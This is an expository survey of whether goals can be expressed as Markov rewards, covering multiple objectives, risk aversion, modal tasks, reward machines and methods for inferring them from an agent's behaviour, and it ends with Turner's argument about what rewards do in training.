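Most practical tasks have more than one objective. Skalse and Abate consider a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on several Markov rewards, all with the same environment and discount factor. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards also reproduces it.

Suppose a robot serves two people, Anna and Ben. At each step it helps one of them, which gives that person a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always helping Anna gives her a return of 10 and Ben 0. Always helping Ben does the reverse, and tossing a fair coin at every step gives each of them 5 on average. If the goal is to maximize the lower of the two expected returns, coin-tossing is best, because it scores 5 and the other two policies score 0. But under any weighted sum of the two rewards, the value of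 coin-tossing is the average of the other two policies' values, so it cannot be higher than both.

Other natural rules also fail, except in degenerate cases. One counts how many objectives reach a set threshold. Another maximises one objective subject to a minimum on a second, as in the previous section's example of the courier with a battery budget. A third ranks the objectives in strict order of priority, so a lower one matters only when the higher ones tie.

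Shakerinava and colleagues apply strict priorities to safety. Under their Safety First axiom, a gamble with any chance of one terrible outcome is worse than every safe gamble. Suppose the terrible outcome is the courier hitting a pedestrian. Plan A delivers ten parcels with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone, and plan B delivers one parcel with no chance of it. A single reward ranks B higher only if the penalty for hitting someone is worth more than about 9 million parcels. With a penalty of 10 million, a plan that delivers ten parcels with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting someone loses only 0.01 parcels in expectation, so it ranks above B, which the axiom forbids. Any larger finite penalty fails in the same way when the probability is small enough.

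A list of two numbers, of the kind Hausner described, solves this. The first tracks the probability of staying safe and the second is an ordinary reward. An agent with such a goal always has an optimal policy that is stationary, deterministic and best from every starting state, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. With constraints like the battery budget, however, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities suit only goals that allow no trade-offs, that such goals may be uncommon, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

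Even a weighted sum of objectives can't be written as a Markov reward when the objectives discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because the pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, because the benefits last. Adding the two returns gives the following values.

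| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no Markov way of combining the objectives avoids this in general. The proof assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. It also assumes that if two options rank equally under every objective, they rank equally under the combination. Two technical conditions are that the method must work for any set of objectives and that each objective must make some difference.

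A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 implies that the combined value must then be a weighted sum. If two futures are equally good for work but not for play, putting the same step in front of both multiplies the difference in their combined value by play's discount factor, 0.5. If they are equally good for play but not for work, the difference is multiplied by work's discount factor, 0.9. But the combined value needs a single discount factor for that step, which can't be both 0.5 and 0.9. This conflict doesn't arise if the objectives have the same discount factor.

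Pitis solves it by adding one number per objective to the state, such as how much that objective now counts. After the first day, play counts for 0.5 and work for 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. The drawback is that the less patient objective gradually loses its influence. After ten days, play has less than 0.3 per cent of its original weight relative to work. That may be fine for one person's plans, but it is harder to accept if the objectives belong to two people who share a robot, or to different generations. Pitis also proposes a scheme that treats generations more fairly but gives up dynamic consistency.

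### Risk

An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent to risk. Skalse and Abate compare a sure return of 5 with a gamble that returns 11 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious person might well take the 5. Economists model caution with a utility function that flattens out as the amount grows, such as the square root. With the square root, the sure return has a utility of √5, about 2.24, which is higher than the gamble's expected utility of ½√11, about 1.66.

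If this is the only choice the agent makes, a Markov reward can express the preference. The designer assigns a reward of 2.24 to the sure option and 3.32, the square root of 11, to winning the gamble.

Now suppose that the agent has already collected 100 when it gets the offer, ignoring discounting. The sure option gives √105 ≈ 10.247 and the gamble gives ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.268, so the gamble is now better. The preference switches when the earlier earnings pass about 10.1. A Markov reward cannot express this switch unless the state records how much the agent has earned, because the reward has to be the same for the same choice whatever came before.

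Skalse and Abate prove a general version. Suppose two Markov rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5, and their returns rank all trajectories in the same order. Then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no new reward with the same discount factor can make the return equal the square root or logarithm of the original return, or any other standard risk-averse utility of it. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem holds below 0.5, but discount factors in practice are nearly always higher.

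The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies the whole history and a Markov reward can express any transformation of the return. The single choice above is an example. Skalse and Abate reply that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to build such a reward, and that it would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

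The assumption of one fixed discount factor is also important. Let G be a plain sum of non-negative rewards, and let the utility be 1 − e^(−αG) for some positive α, which is another standard model of caution. Putting a step with reward r in front of a future with return G gives

1 − e^(−α(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)(1 − e^(−αG))

This is the form in the Markov Reward Theorem from the previous section, with a reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a discount of e^(−αr) for the step. So an agent that is cautious in this way has a Markov reward, provided that the discount can vary from step to step. This is because past earnings don't affect such an agent's choices, as they would with the square root or the logarithm.

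### Several environments

Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In their example, the agent starts at random in one of two rooms. In the first environment, action 1 keeps it in the same room and action 2 moves it to the other room, while in the second the effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2. In the first environment, this policy ends up staying in room 1, so a reward for being in room 1 works. In the second, it ends up staying in room 2, so the reward has to be for being in room 2.

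The proof is limited to rewards that depend only on the state. Rewarding the right action in each room would express this task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect there are similar cases for rewards that depend on actions, but don't give one.

Skalse and Abate give a stronger example, the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". It requires the agent only to keep the option of returning, not to return. They call such tasks modal because the tasks concern what is possible as well as what happens, and they model them with a reward that also depends on the environment's transition function. For instance, the agent might get a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 whenever it enters a state from which it can't return to the start.

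In any one environment, this is an ordinary Markov reward, because a designer who knows the transitions can list the states with no way back. But no single Markov reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the dependence on transitions doesn't change how policies rank. Suppose a courier robot's shortest route passes through a door. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The step through the door should carry a penalty of 1 in the second building and none in the first, even though the state, action and next state are the same. An observer who fits a Markov reward to the robot's behaviour in the first building and applies it to the second will wrongly predict that the robot will use the door there.

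Modal tasks are useful for safety. Accidents may happen more easily in the real world than in the simulator where an agent trained. Telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state leaves a margin for this difference, unlike a rule that only forbids the unsafe states themselves. Much research on preventing side effects also uses tasks of this form.

### Seventeen ways to write a goal

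If Markov rewards are too narrow, another formalism might be able to express every goal. Rohan Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, from Markov rewards to arbitrary rankings of policies, in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether the first formalism can express every policy ordering that the second can, in every environment.

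Five of the alternatives to Markov rewards can each express some goals that the other four can't: reward machines, linear temporal logic (a language for conditions such as "eventually" and "always"), long-run average reward, rewards with a bonus or penalty for how the policy randomises, and nonlinear functions of the expected return. The broadest formalisms, such as arbitrary rankings of policies, can express everything these five can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimise in general.

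Suppose the robot on the three squares has the goal of reaching the right square eventually, no matter when. Any robot that moves right with some fixed positive probability at each step is certain to get there, so all such robots are equally good and only "always move left" fails. Temporal logic can express this goal directly, but a Markov reward with a fixed discount factor below 1 cannot, because the value it gives a policy changes smoothly as the policy changes. Under the original reward, a robot that moves right one time in a hundred has a value below 0.001, almost the same as the 0 for always moving left. However, a temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, which a Markov reward can easily do. Long-run average reward can't distinguish policies that differ only in how they begin.

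The comparison covers only stationary policies, although agents with history-dependent goals often need memory to pursue them, and some of the results would change if it included policies with memory. Some proofs also rely on constructions that no computer could carry out. For example, one proof uses a Markov reward that gives every trajectory a different return, and then a function that recovers the whole trajectory from its return, which takes unlimited precision.

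### Are the missing goals incoherent?

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that if no reward function can express something, it isn't a proper goal. Whether this reply is fair depends on which axiom the goal breaks. The "fifth axiom" here is temporal γ-indifference.

| Goal | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|
| Use a different signal at each door | Fifth only |
| Maximise the expected square root of the total | Fifth only |
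| Add up objectives with different discount factors | Fifth only |
| Put safety strictly first | Continuity only |
| Do the best for whoever is worse off | Independence |
| Reach as many thresholds as possible | Independence and continuity |
| Stay within a budget on average | Independence and continuity |
| Eventually reach a square | None, if the discount can vary |
| Always be able to return | None in any one environment |

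The charge of incoherence is strongest against goals that violate independence, but even there it is not always convincing. A goal of maximising the expected return of the worse-off person ranks always helping Anna and always helping Ben equally. Independence then implies that a coin toss between the two is no better than either, but the goal ranks it higher. Someone who cares about fairness may well reject independence rather than the goal. It is harder to defend a goal of maximising the mean return minus four times its variance. This goal correctly ranks a sure return of 1 above a sure return of 0, but a fair coin toss between them has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5. An agent with this goal would therefore choose a certain 0 over an even chance of 1.

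Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent with a variance penalty first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. This policy needs memory, so no Markov reward over the original states makes it the only optimal one. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and point out that adding memory to the state solves it. With memory, a Markov reward can single out the best policy, but the coin toss is no more attractive than before, so the goal as a whole still breaks independence.

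The goals that break only the fifth axiom are coherent by the usual standard, since each has a utility function over histories. For the square root, the sure 5 has 0.58 more utility than the gamble when the choice comes first, but 0.02 less after a step worth 100. Under the fifth axiom, a step can only multiply such differences by a non-negative discount, which can't reverse them. For the two doors, ringing the bell at the front makes the lamp the better choice at the back, and flashing the lamp at the front makes the bell better. No non-negative discounts can produce both preferences.

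The last two goals in the table fail for other reasons. The requirement of a fixed discount below 1 excludes eventually reaching a square. This is the same kind of goal as "do A at least once", which the previous section expressed as a Markov reward with a discount of 1 until success and 0 afterwards. Being able to return is not a preference over histories, because the same history can be acceptable in one building and a mistake in another, so axioms about histories can't be used to judge whether this goal is reasonable.

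Bowling and colleagues also object to defining goals as sets of acceptable policies. If a goal is just a policy, achieving it takes no intelligence beyond carrying out the policy or rewriting it in another form. The definition also allows some strange goals. In another example from Abel and colleagues, the agent can never reach one of the two states, but the task still requires a particular action there. No reward can distinguish two policies that behave identically in practice, and it is hard to see why one should. Bowling and colleagues instead define goals over histories, which leaves the agent to work out how to achieve them.

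This is a good reason to ignore the unreachable state, but not the two-door task, because Alice can state that task as a ranking of trajectories without mentioning policies. It is not a reason to ignore the risk-averse goals either, since they are preferences over returns. Applying the objection to trained agents also raises a problem, because training produces only a policy. Anyone who wants to define the agent's goal over histories instead has to explain what in the agent determines how it ranks them.

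## The view that richer reward languages repair the theory

Many goals can't be expressed by a Markov reward because the value of the next step depends on something the state doesn't record. Some researchers therefore keep reward functions and enlarge the state to include the missing information. If this works, it suggests that a small memory of its progress could determine how an agent ranks histories. An observer would then have to infer the memory as well as the rewards.

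### Adding memory to the state

The guard robot that should use a different signal at each door needs very little memory. If the state records the door and the last signal, a reward of 1 for every signal that differs from the previous one expresses the task. A robot that alternates signals earns 1 at every door after the first, and a robot that repeats the same signal earns nothing.

At the other extreme, the state could record the whole history. Every history-dependent reward then becomes Markov, but the agent never meets the same state twice. A robot with two actions has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps, and what it learns from one does not directly apply to the others. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) note in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* that if rewards and transitions can depend on the history in any way, no learner can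 guarantee a nearly optimal policy from a reasonable amount of experience. State augmentation is therefore useful only if the memory keeps just the few facts that matter.

### Reward machines

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and three colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 as a standard form for this kind of memory. A reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set of nodes, which are the machine's internal states;
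- a start node u_I;
- a finite set of labels, such as "in room A";
- a transition function δ_u(u, ℓ), which gives the next node when the machine is in node u and reads label ℓ;
- an output function δ_r(u, ℓ), which gives the reward for that step.

A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment by labelling each state. Some versions, including the one in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024), label whole steps instead, so that a label can also depend on the action. The guard robot needs this version because its signals are actions.

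The usual example is a patrol. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use a grid of 16 cells divided into four rooms, A, B, C and D. The robot moves in the four compass directions and occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell. It has to visit the rooms in alphabetical order and then start again. Suppose it earns 1 for completing each round. Four nodes are enough:

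| Node | What the robot needs next | Label that changes the node | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Room A | A | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | Room B | B | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ | Room C | C | u₃ | 0 |
| u₃ | Room D | D | u₀ | 1 |

Any other label leaves the node unchanged and gives no reward. Suppose the robot passes through three cells in room A, one in B and one in C, so the machine reads A, A, A, B, C. The first A moves it from u₀ to u₁, and the next two change nothing. B moves it to u₂ and C to u₃. If the robot now enters D, it earns a reward of 1 and the machine returns to u₀. If the robot had entered C before B, the machine would have stayed in u₁ until the robot reached B. Infinitely many histories lead to each node. For example, A–B, A–A–B and A–C–A–B all lead to u₂.

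To get an ordinary MDP back, researchers combine the environment and the machine into a product. Its states are pairs (s, u) of a cell and a node. The cell changes as before, and the node follows from the label of the new cell:

P′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The reward for this step is δ_r(u, L(s′)), which depends only on the current pair and the next cell, so it is Markov. Stepping from room C into room D earns 1 when the machine is in u₃ and 0 when it is in u₁. The patrol has 16 × 4 = 64 pairs, but only 48 can occur. For instance, the robot can't be in room A while the machine is in u₀, because entering A moves the machine to u₁.

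Standard algorithms can now learn the task. With discounted reward, the product has an optimal policy that depends only on the current pair. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this policy has finite memory in the original environment. Here the robot only has to remember which of the four rooms comes next.

### The reward so far as memory

The state can also record the total x that the agent has earned so far. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total needs this record, and its reward for a step that adds r can then be √(x + r) − √x. With this reward, the agent prefers the sure 5 to the gamble on 11 at first, but prefers the gamble once it has earned enough.

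Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, study how to copy an expert's attitude to risk. Copying the expert's average return doesn't require memory. For every policy, there is one that depends only on the current state and time, and has the same probability of being in each state and taking each action at each time. The two policies have the same expected return, but their returns may be distributed quite differently. Lazzati and Metelli measure this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that there is a task with only three steps in which every policy without memory has a return distribution at least 0.5 away from the expert's.

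The variance-penalized agent from the previous section shows how this happens. It receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses the opposite, so its total is always 1. A copy without memory chooses 1 with some fixed probability p, so its total is 0 with probability (1 − p)/2 and 2 with probability p/2. Whatever p is, the copy's total is therefore one unit away from the original agent's with probability 1/2.

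Lazzati and Metelli close the gap with a policy that remembers the total reward so far. For each combination of state, time and total reward, it chooses each action as often as the expert does on average. They prove that its returns have exactly the same distribution as the expert's, even if the expert also responds to other parts of the history.

The memory can be large because every trajectory may have a different total. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there can be about 260 trillion totals. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a multiple of a small number θ. For rewards between 0 and 1 over H steps, this leaves about H/θ totals and moves the distribution by at most Hθ. With 10 steps and θ = 0.01, there are about a thousand totals and the error is at most 0.1.

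Most of their analysis assumes that the observer knows the expert's reward. To use the same kind of memory for a trained agent with an unknown goal, an observer would first have to find out what the agent is adding up.

### Goals that finite machines cannot express

*Reward Machines* (2020) states that a machine can represent exactly those rewards that depend on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which describe the patterns a finite automaton can recognise. These patterns include loops, conditions and subtasks that overlap in time, but not unlimited counting. Suppose the guard robot must ring the bell at the front door any number of times and then ring the one at the back the same number of times. A machine with 10 nodes reaches the same node after two of the counts from 0 to 10, and from then on it can't distinguish them. A machine with more nodes can count further,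 but only up to some limit.

The running total has the same problem if it can grow forever, and so does the agent that adds up work and play with different discount factors. With a common discount factor of 0.9, its goal amounts to a reward of 0.3 for every day of work. Play earns 0.5 on the first day and five ninths of the previous day's amount on each day after that. A finite machine can't give infinitely many different rewards, but one that counts ten days and then gives nothing for play is a good approximation, because play has almost no weight left by then.

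A reward machine can't express goals that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of independence or continuity, however much memory it has. It is a Markov reward on the product of environment and machine states, so it gives every history a utility, and the resulting preferences satisfy all four axioms.

| Goal | What the memory must hold | Nodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the parcel | Whether the robot has it | 2 |
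| Use a different signal each time | The last signal, if any | 3 |
| Post the letter and lock the door | Which errands are done | 4 |
| Maximise the expected square root of the total | The total so far | No finite number; rounding gives an approximation |
| Combine different discount factors | The time elapsed | No finite number; a limited count gives an approximation |
| Help whoever is worse off, or put safety strictly first | No memory is enough | None |

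Richer reward languages also can't express the goal "always be able to return to the start" unless a label marks the doors that lock behind the robot. That label would contain information about what is possible in the building, which a record of the robot's past doesn't provide.

### What behaviour reveals about a machine

Shehab and colleagues study how much of a reward machine an observer can recover when the machine is an agent's goal and the observer sees only the states, their labels and the agent's actions. Most earlier methods for learning reward machines make the problem easier by showing the learner the rewards, the nodes or a teacher's answers to its questions. Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent knows its current node, acts on the product and follows the maximal causal entropy policy, one of the two noisily optimal policies from the first section.

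The observer can't condition on the node, so Shehab and colleagues condition on the sequence of labels so far. The result is the prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state after each label sequence σ that the environment allows:

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π_Prod(a | s, δ*_u(u_I, σ))

Here π_Prod is the agent's policy on the product, and δ*_u(u_I, σ) is the node that the machine reaches from the start node after reading σ. Even with unlimited data, an observer of the agent's behaviour can learn only the prefix tree policy. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies lead to the same prefix tree policy there, so an observer cannot tell them apart.

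Policy-equivalence includes a simpler ambiguity, which *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes and which arises even when the learner sees the rewards. Several machines may give the same rewards for every label sequence that occurs in an environment and differ only on sequences that never occur. For example, if no cell of room A touches room C, the data cannot show what the machine does when C immediately follows A.

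A machine with one node has no memory. Its prefix tree policy is the same after every label sequence, so it is an ordinary stationary policy. Two such machines are policy-equivalent if their rewards lead to the same noisily optimal policy. This is the ordinary equivalence class of potential shaping and redistribution, except that a reward can depend only on the label of the next state. If all the cells in a room share a label, a change to the reward cannot treat them differently.

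Larger machines have a further ambiguity. If each node u has a potential Φ(u), we can add γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′, including when u′ is the same as u. This is potential shaping on the product, and the new reward still depends only on the node and the label, so the new machine is policy-equivalent to the old one. In the patrol, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for u₀ to u₃, the robot now earns 0.18 for reaching A, 0.16 for B, 0.14 for C and 0.4 for D. Between reaching A and reaching D, it also loses between 0.02 and 0.06 on each step that doesn't reach the next location.

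The original machine describes a robot that cares only about completed rounds, while the new one describes a robot that values each room and dislikes delay. Both machines produce the same behaviour, down to the probability of each action. A richer reward language lets rewards depend on past events, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity of ordinary rewards.

### Finding the machine

The algorithm relies on the lemma that if the agent behaves differently in the same state after two label sequences, the two sequences must lead to different nodes. This holds because if they led to the same node u, both prefix tree probabilities would equal π_Prod(a | s, u).

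In the same cell of room B, the patrolling robot tends to head for C after A–B, but for A after A–B–C–D–C–B, because it has then finished a round and doubled back. These two sequences therefore need different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example and collect every negative example up to some sequence length, which they call the depth.

They then turn the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether any choice of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. For each node i, label k and node j, a variable is true if label k takes the machine from i to j. The patrol machine, with four nodes and four labels, has 64 such variables. There are two main conditions:

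- Each label leads from each node to exactly one node.
- The two sequences in each negative example end in different nodes.

Shehab and colleagues write the second condition by collecting the variables for each label in a matrix. Multiplying these matrices in the order of a label sequence gives a list with a single 1, which marks the node where the sequence ends. The lists for the two sequences must have their 1s in different places.

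A third, optional condition applies if the time spent on a subtask doesn't matter. The machine must then stay at a node when the label that led there repeats, so A–A–A–B counts as A–B, and the algorithm can drop most of the longer negative examples.

The algorithm starts with one node and adds nodes until the conditions have a solution, so the machine has as few nodes as the evidence allows. It then builds the product and uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to fill in the rewards.

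No observer can collect infinitely long label sequences, so Shehab and colleagues prove that a finite depth is enough. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u_max nodes, a depth of

|S| × u_max²

guarantees that the algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. The proof runs two candidate machines side by side in the environment. At each moment there is a state, a node of the first machine and a node of the second, which makes at most |S| × u_max² combinations. A longer sequence must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same place. Anything that a very long sequence could show about the machines, a shorter one shows as well.

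For the patrol, the sufficient depth is 16 × 4² = 256. With four labels there can be 4²⁵⁶ sequences of that length, a 155-digit number, so nobody could check them all. The examples needed much less depth. They all used γ = 0.9 and gave the observer the agent's exact action probabilities up to the stated depth.

| Task | States | Nodes in the true machine | Depth used | Sufficient depth | Negative examples | Solver time (seconds) |
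|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 6 | 256 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 9 | 144 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements | 60 | 3 | 9 | 540 | 31,656 | 0.56 |
| Stack blocks, avoid a bad arrangement | 60 | 4 | 8 | 960 | 24,763 | 0.48 |

In the patrol, the solver found six solutions, all of them the true machine under different node names. The start node is fixed, and the other three can be named in six ways. Without the third condition, the same task had 168,341 negative examples and took 6.97 seconds. In the second example, there is a hallway between the rooms, so reaching u₃ takes the sequence A–H–B–H–C instead of A–B–C, and the observer needs longer sequences. The algorithm recovered the true machine in this example and the next, again apart from the names of the nodes.

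The last example had a different result. The robot should build arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through arrangement d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step forever. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, nothing the robot does later changes its reward, so it acts completely at random, and an observer can't tell the node for success from the node for failure.

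When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fitted. With only three, it found one, not counting renamed copies, and that machine must merge success with failure. The merged machine can still explain the robot's choices. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 forever is worth 10, so one-time rewards of about 10 for reaching b and 0.2 for reaching d have the same effect. But an observer could not tell from this machine, or from any other that fits, whether the robot regarded its task as accomplished.

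The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), drops the assumption that the observer knows the action probabilities exactly. The researchers estimate the probabilities from a finite set of demonstrations, put confidence bounds on the estimates, and use a variant of the solver that can discard negative examples caused by estimation errors. They also test the method on a robotic arm with continuous states and on recordings of mice in a maze. The mouse test is the closest to the case of a trained network because nobody built a reward machine into the mice, but this also means there is no true machine to compare the result with.

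### Weighing machines by probability

The SAT method treats each difference in behaviour as a hard constraint. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, instead ask which machine is most probable given the agent's choices. For each candidate machine R, they build the product and calculate Q, the value of each action in each state after each label history. They assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, which makes the probability of the demonstrations D proportional to

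∏ᵢ exp(αQ(sᵢ, λᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Σₐ exp(αQ(sᵢ, λᵢ, a, R))

Here λᵢ is the label sequence before the i-th choice, and α is the noise parameter, called β in the first section. Multiplying by a prior probability for R gives the machine's score. The prior favours simple machines, in which most labels leave the node unchanged and most rewards are zero.

Ordinary Bayesian methods often average over many candidate rewards, but there is no obvious way to average two machines with different connections. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single best machine. Even with four nodes and four labels, there are about 4.3 billion ways to connect the nodes, before choosing any rewards. They search with simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck, but less often as the search goes on. Changing one connection or reward at a time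 was not enough to escape poor solutions, so they change several at once early in the search.

They tested the method on three small grids and then trained a new agent on the inferred machine. The table gives the average reward per episode under the true machine.

| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, avoid lava, dry off after getting wet | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
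| Bring coffee to the office, avoid the decorations | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The same, with strong coffee worth 2 and weak coffee worth 1 | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The new agent did better than the expert in two tasks because the expert made deliberate random errors and the new agent didn't. In the last task, it got the maximum possible reward. This shows that the inferred machines are good enough to train on in the same grid. It is weaker evidence that they are the right machines, since very different rewards can have the same optimal policy. Topper and colleagues gave the algorithm the number of nodes and the list of possible reward values, and they tuned α by hand.

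The problem is easier when the machine's structure is given. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) starts with a hand-written machine whose reward values are blank and infers the values from a few demonstrations. The completed machine also worked well in other layouts of the same task. This approach suits a designer who knows the steps of a task but not their relative importance, whereas an observer of a trained agent usually doesn't know the steps.

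Two extensions make reward machines probabilistic. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) lets each output be a probability distribution over rewards. In its example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum and sells it at fluctuating prices. An ordinary reward machine that has to match every noisy reward exactly either can't fit the data or grows far too large.

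Corazza and colleagues prove that two stochastic machines lead to the same optimal policy if their expected rewards agree after every label sequence. This simplifies learning from rewards, but it also means that someone who sees only an optimal agent's behaviour can't recover the noise. Their algorithm uses the rewards themselves, so it is useful for trainers who want to model a noisy training signal, but it doesn't infer an agent's goal.

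In the other extension, which Bourel and colleagues use, transitions between nodes can be random. In one of their tasks, the agent has to do the laundry, and a washing machine starts 95 per cent of the time with an access card and 1 per cent of the time without one. They assume that the learner can see the current node. If an observer can't see it, the lemma behind the SAT method fails, because the same label sequence can lead to different nodes.

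### Applying the methods to a trained network

Both methods for inferring reward machines from behaviour need the labels, the number of nodes or a limit on it, a model of the environment, and a noisily optimal agent. These requirements are reasonable for a simulated robot that a researcher has programmed to follow a reward machine, but harder to justify for a neural network that learned its policy in training.

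In the patrol, the labels are the rooms. For the CoinRun agent, an observer would have to choose the labels, perhaps "touched the coin", "reached the far end" and "died", and the method could only find goals about these events. If the observer left out an event that affects the agent, the same label sequence would stand for several situations, and the prefix tree policy would record the average of the agent's different behaviours in them, an error that is hard to see.

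Most methods for learning such tasks from demonstrations assume that the labels are known at every step, according to *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), and learning the labels together with the task remains difficult in continuous environments. Corazza and colleagues suggest using the raw steps when no labels are available. That works in a grid with 16 cells, but hardly any frame of a video game would occur twice, so there would be almost no repeated labels to learn from. An observer's labels also may not match the concepts the agent uses.

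The limit on the number of nodes depends on the network's design. If a network sees only the current state and has no memory, its behaviour can depend on the history only through that state. There are then no negative examples, and the SAT method returns a single node. If such an agent had the CoinRun goal of *first* reaching the end, the word "first" would not affect its choices. A network with memory may need many nodes. A language model, for example, can use the entire preceding text when it chooses each word, and its design gives no reason to expect that a handful of nodes would be enough. An observer can raise the limit, but the sufficient depth grows with the square of the limit.

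The environment model is the easiest requirement to meet when the agent was trained in a simulator, because the trainers can run it as often as they like. But both methods use a complete table of the environment's states and transition probabilities, which running a simulator does not by itself provide. The sufficient depth also grows in proportion to the number of states, and is 16 million steps with a million states and four nodes. For an agent that works on the open internet, no such table exists. Even a complete table would only support conclusions about the environment it describes, since policy-equivalence is relative to that environment.

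The SAT method assumes noisy optimality for two reasons. The noise ensures that the agent eventually tries every possible label sequence, and optimality lets the observer turn action probabilities into rewards in the final step. The lemma about nodes requires only that the agent's choices depend on the state and the node alone. So an observer could infer the machine's structure from a badly trained agent, provided that the agent explored enough, and would go wrong only when filling in the rewards.

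The structure may then have little to do with a goal. Suppose a patrolling network has accidentally learned to turn left slightly more often in room C if it has been in room A twice. The lemma requires an extra node for this habit. The confidence bounds in the journal version guard against apparent differences caused by too little data, but this difference is real and would remain with more data. The nodes record every way in which the past affects the network's behaviour, whether or not the effect relates to its goal.

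## The view that trained agents do not have reward functions

The methods for inferring reward machines assume that a trained network has a goal. Some researchers doubt this. They think training with a reward gives a network a collection of learned responses to particular situations, and that there may be no reward function, with or without memory, that usefully summarizes them.

### What a reward does in training

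The best-known argument in this direction is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher. The essay is about deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train neural networks. Turner predicts that trained agents will not care mainly about getting reward. He also argues that a reward doesn't express how good anything is, because it is a signal that changes a network, whereas a utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are.

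REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner has in mind, shows how the change works. The network's weights θ determine the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. After a run, the algorithm adjusts the weights for every action the agent took:

θ ← θ + αG∇log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, G is the return from that action onwards, and the gradient ∇log π(a | s) points in the direction that raises the action's probability fastest. Methods of this kind are called policy-gradient methods.

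Suppose the robot on the three squares has one weight θ for the left square and moves right from there with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50 per cent at θ = 0. The robot moves right twice and earns the reward of 1, so G = 0.9 for the first move. The gradient is 0.5, and with α = 1 the weight rises to 0.45, which makes the probability of moving right 61 per cent. The reward's only effect was to set the size of this change, and the robot keeps no record of the reward or of the square that earned it. If the trainers switch the reward off, the robot will still move right from the left square 61 per cent of the time.

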